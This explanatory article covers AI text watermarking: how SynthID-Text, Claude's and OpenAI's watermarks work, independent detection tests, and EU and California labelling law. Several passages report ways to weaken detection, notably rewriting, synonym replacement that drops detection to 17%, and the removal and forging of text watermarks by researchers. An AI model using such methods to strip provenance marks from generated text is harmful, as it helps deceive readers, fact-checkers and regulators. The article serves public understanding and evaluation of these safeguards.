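Rewriting can make SynthID-Text's watermark harder to detect, partly because of how the system calculates its scores. If a score depends on a token and the four before it, all five must remain unchanged. Random changes to half the tokens would leave about 3% of these sequences intact, compared with 25% of the pairs used in the simplest Maryland scheme. More would usually survive real edits, which tend to cluster and leave whole phrases untouched. The longer sequence also makes the scoring pattern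 harder for outsiders to work out.

### The Gemini trial

For the Nature paper, Google DeepMind compared watermarked and ordinary answers across about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

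The trial is strong evidence that a company can watermark text at this scale without annoying its users. It shows less about how well the watermark works for detection, since users' thumbs-up ratings don't depend on whether anyone can find the signal. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the trial itself, published only totals, and used the setting designed to leave the quality of a single response unchanged. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind claimed very high accuracy for the tool but said "it's not 100% foolproof".

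### Independent tests

Outsiders can use the open-source release to measure what the Gemini trial did not. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that they can't easily do so on Gemini itself, because its interface gives only a yes or no, not a score.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version on two small open models. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark, and attempted 364 programming problems ten times each way. The researchers set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of unwatermarked text. In the table, "ranked correctly" is how often a watermarked text scored higher than an unwatermarked one. Guessing would give 50%.

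| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Prose ranked correctly, full length | 78% | 82% |
| Code ranked correctly, full length | 55% | 57% |
| Code that worked, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code that worked, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

These catch rates are far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer reported at 200 tokens, even though Kirchenbauer's threshold was much stricter. The results aren't directly comparable, because the Maryland bonus distorts the model's choices and so leaves a stronger signal. Kirchenbauer also used an older model that continued news stories, while Nemecek and colleagues used models trained to answer questions, which probably have fewer plausible next words to choose from. Nemecek and colleagues also scored texts by the plain average, but Google's release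 includes a trained detector as well, which may do better.

Even a modest catch rate can be useful if false positives are rare. Suppose the school from the earlier example checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and all 100 AI essays come from a model with this watermark. Checking for the watermark would catch 56 to 59 of them and wrongly flag nine of the 900 human essays, so about 86% of the flagged essays would be AI-generated. With OpenAI's classifier, the figure was 24%. But students could switch to a model without a watermark.

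In code, however, the detector could barely find the watermark. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without it, because the model had no real choice to make. Most samples were also short. The watermark did little harm to the code, with a drop of about three percentage points on one model and none on the other.

### Claude and the question of who can check

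The largest known adoption of SynthID-Text outside Google came in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would use a version of it to comply with EU law. OpenAI had built its own text watermark by 2024 but did not release it.

Many Claude users objected that the watermark would spoil the model's code. Based on their results, Nemecek and colleagues consider this fear largely disproportionate. Anthropic says that it doesn't apply the watermark where only one output is correct, and that code therefore carries less of it than most other text. The company also says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will.

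A positive result doesn't prove that the ideas or the first draft came from Claude, because the watermark may also show up when Claude heavily reworks a person's essay. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish heavy editing from writing. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude also carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. Non-native writers, who faced false accusations because of early detectors, could face them again if they use Claude to edit or translate their own work, even though the test result would be technically correct.

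Anthropic also says that the watermark doesn't identify users or organisations. The published SynthID-Text method carries no such information, but Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matches. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but argue that outsiders can't rule it out without an audit. They add that outsiders can't use the open-source version to measure the error rates of Claude's or Gemini's detector, because the companies don't disclose their settings.

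Most readers can't check text for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes text detection as a private preview, open to bodies such as regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to businesses that must check their own output. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October 2026, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only images, video and audio as accepted file types. A teacher with access to Anthropic's detector still couldn't use it to identify an essay from Gemini, which uses a different key.

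## Watermarks and labels as an answer to disinformation

Heikkilä wanted AI companies to mark what their models produce, but she didn't expect this to stop disinformation. In the December 2022 newsletter about AI text polluting the web, she wrote that technical fixes "come with big caveats". In February 2024, after Meta, Google and OpenAI had all announced labelling plans, she wrote in her MIT Technology Review newsletter that she was "pretty skeptical" of voluntary rules, because companies can change them at will and nobody holds the companies to account. She also called the announcements "extremely welcome" and much better than the status quo. That July she graded the companies' watermarking work "Good", but called such measures neat technical solutions to a "messy socio-technical problem".

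Heikkilä objected to relying on marks alone and on the goodwill of the companies that add them, but not to the marks themselves. In the February 2024 newsletter, she wanted every developer, including small startups, to watermark everything their models made.

### What has to go right

A watermark or label can protect people from disinformation only if the AI tool's developer adds it, it survives copying, someone can check for it, and the result of that check changes what people believe or what platforms do. Heikkilä's reporting shows how each of these conditions can fail.

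In June 2024 Heikkilä covered AudioSeal, Meta's watermark for AI-generated speech. It consists of two neural networks trained together, one to add an inaudible signal and the other to detect it. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that can locate the signal down to a single audio sample, so it could pick out ten cloned seconds in an hour-long recording. Meta's team told her that it detected the watermark with 90% to 100% accuracy. But Meta also said it had no plans to use AudioSeal on speech from its own tools, and the detector can't identify AI-generated speech that has no watermark, however accurate it is.

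C2PA, the standard for signed provenance metadata, can fail when someone copies the content. Each camera, editing program or AI tool that supports it can add to a file's history, according to *The race to find a better way to label AI*, a 2023 MIT Technology Review article by a colleague of Heikkilä's. Altering the signed record leaves evidence of tampering, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record. Most ordinary photographs never had one, so viewers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

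Google DeepMind designed SynthID to avoid this problem by putting the signal in an image's pixels. According to *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023), the watermark remains detectable after filters, colour changes and JPEG compression, but not after every extreme manipulation. When Heikkilä covered the launch in August 2023, only a limited number of Google's cloud customers could use the tool, and it recognised only images from Google's own generator, Imagen. A journalist could not have used it to determine whether a suspicious picture from an unknown source was AI-generated.

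Even a mark that passes all these tests shows only how something was made, so marks are more useful against faked voices and events than against false text. Heikkilä's February 2024 newsletter mentioned robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told people not to vote. A label would have helped because the deception depended on listeners believing that Biden was speaking. But a label wouldn't show whether a written claim about when the polls close is true, since a person can write a false claim and a model can translate a correct one.

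Claire Leibowicz, who led work on media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Heikkilä for the AudioSeal article that she was unconvinced watermarks would increase public trust in what people see and hear. One reason was that people can remove and forge them, as the ETH Zürich researchers had just done with text watermarks. Facebook labelled more than 180 million posts as misinformation before the 2020 US election, but Heikkilä's colleague noted that considerable problems remained.

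These losses multiply. Suppose 60% of fake images come from tools that add a mark, 70% of those marks survive copying, and platforms check half of the images that still have one. Only 21% of the fakes would then get a label.

Heikkilä answers this kind of pessimism by quoting Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, who told her that the aim was to create a "perverse customer journey". Each obstacle makes harmful content slower to produce and share, so some people give up, even though a determined person still gets through. On this view, labelling 21% of fakes is worthwhile if it takes little effort. But Ajder was talking about deepfake pornography, which someone can make on impulse with whatever app is at hand. An organised propaganda operation has time to find a tool that adds no mark, and may need only one convincing fake. Ajder's argument is therefore weaker for propaganda, and the labelled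 21% would probably include few of the most dangerous fakes.

### The White House commitments and other pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to develop watermarking or other provenance methods for audio and visual content, but not for text.

A year later Heikkilä asked all seven companies what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. Her "Good" rating for watermarking comes from her scorecard of their replies. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the replies for her, said it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have done the same anyway.

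Bommasani later helped produce a more systematic assessment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies, including nine later signatories, on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53% overall but 92% for watermarking and provenance, the highest for any commitment. The 92% is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got their points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, with Apple scoring zero. Companies could also earn points for documenting a method even if it worked poorly in practice. Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with Heikkilä's.

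In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on election disinformation, which included work on watermarks, metadata and labels. For the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), researchers asked all 27 what they had done, and 12 answered. Fewer than half had filed a progress report for the accord's website. The accord gave outsiders no way to audit the companies' answers, so the researchers had to take them at face value.

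This supports Heikkilä's complaint about accountability, although a company that files no report may still have kept its promise. The Brennan Center also acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. The case for labels in 2024 rested mainly on expected harm, along with smaller incidents such as the Biden calls.

### Why companies held back on text

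In February 2023, Heikkilä asked why OpenAI was developing a text watermark but had not put it in any product. One possible reason, she suggested in her newsletter for MIT Technology Review, was that people would use ChatGPT for harmless tasks such as drafting emails and checking spelling. A watermark on all its output would flag that writing too, which could lead to wrongful accusations.

In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. One reason for holding back was commercial, as some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text. According to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*, OpenAI said it worried that people would get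 around the watermark and that it might affect non-English writers. The worry about non-English writers is close to Heikkilä's point about harmless help.

If only one company watermarks its text, users who want to hide their use of AI can switch to a competitor. The company risks losing customers, and the public benefits little because much of the text those users generate stays unmarked. A rule that covers all the main providers reduces that risk. This is a stronger argument for regulation than the companies' poor record, because it applies even to a company that sincerely wants to watermark its text.

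OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, in response to EU law. One of its developers, Li Xiang, explained it to a Chinese science newspaper (樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*) using the sentence "The weather today is very ...". Suppose the model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible secret keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, but a detector with the right key can check whether a text contains too many of the words that key makes more likely. Because the key only changes the probabilities, the model can still give different answers to the same question.

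Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default only in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch on the watermark for text they generate through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector because it can miss watermarks and produce false positives.

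OpenAI's own figures are the reason for the caution. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. A propagandist could make those substitutions in seconds with another model. If a platform checked a million human-written posts with a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

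### What the law asks of text

In February 2024 Heikkilä was hopeful about binding rules such as the EU's AI Act. In her March 2024 article on the Zürich attacks, she described the Act as requiring watermarks and gave too early a date for its entry into force, which came in August 2024. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it, but it does not specify watermarks. For images, signed metadata can also meet this requirement. Text loses its metadata when people copy and paste it, so her wording was closer to the law's practical effect than to its text.

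The EU also has a separate duty to show people a visible label, and California has its own law, the AI Transparency Act. They treat text very differently:

| | EU machine-readable marking | EU visible label | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of generative AI systems | Those who use AI to produce the content | Providers with at least 1 million monthly users |
| Does it cover text? | Yes | Only some text on matters of public interest | No, only images, video and audio |
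| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Providers that break the EU marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The rule exempts systems that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the user's text, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). This exemption covers Heikkilä's example of a spell-checker, but not her example of an assistant that writes a whole email.

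The visible label for text has a much narrower scope. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that it generally applies only to published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Even then, publishers need no label if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper with an editor can therefore use AI without disclosing it. The owners of an anonymous site that publishes unreviewed AI-generated falsehoods are the least likely to comply, though they are required to label them.

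A voluntary code of practice gives the details. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), signatories agree to use several layers of marking, so that one may survive if another fails. About 190 organisations had signed by mid-August, according to Anthropic.

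### What changed after the deadlines

EU law has changed how companies handle AI-generated text. The 2023 White House commitments did not cover text, and OpenAI did not release a text watermark it had finished. Anthropic and OpenAI then both announced text watermarks within about two months of the EU's August deadline, and both cited the law as the reason. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) called this a regulatory-driven turn. Google was an exception, having voluntarily watermarked Gemini's text since 2024.

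Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, many of them released before August, and applies the watermark worldwide. The watermark may be unreliable on six of them if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The French company Mistral published its own method on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91% to 95% of watermarked responses of 256 tokens, with a target false positive rate of one in 1,000. The method beat both SynthID-Text and textGrain in Mistral's comparison.

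Checking for watermarks has improved less. Each company uses its own key, and Silicon Canals points out that there is no single EU watermark. A fact-checker who wants to know whether any major model wrote a suspicious article must get access to several detectors and try each one. A study for the European Commission (2026), whose criteria included ease of checking and a unified approach to detection, called existing techniques for marking text promising. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Even compatible detectors would not cover text from a freely downloadable model whose user has switched the watermark off.

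Early evidence suggests that compliance is poor for images, audio and video. Before the new duties applied, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and adequate deepfake labels in 18%. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven appeared to have none, although the California law already required one. Only one of the companies with a detector had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

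The test took place in the first month of the new rules, so some companies may simply have been late to comply. The failures of the existing detectors are harder to excuse, because a company checking for its own watermark has the key and knows the method, which should make detection easiest.

Even with better detectors, viewers of political ads might not be told that AI was used. California's law puts duties on the companies that make AI tools, so a campaign could publish a video with a hidden watermark without disclosing this to viewers. Viewers could learn from a visible label that a video was made with AI, but not whether it was deceptive. The same label could appear on a video that uses AI in place of stock footage and on one that shows an opponent giving a speech that never took place.
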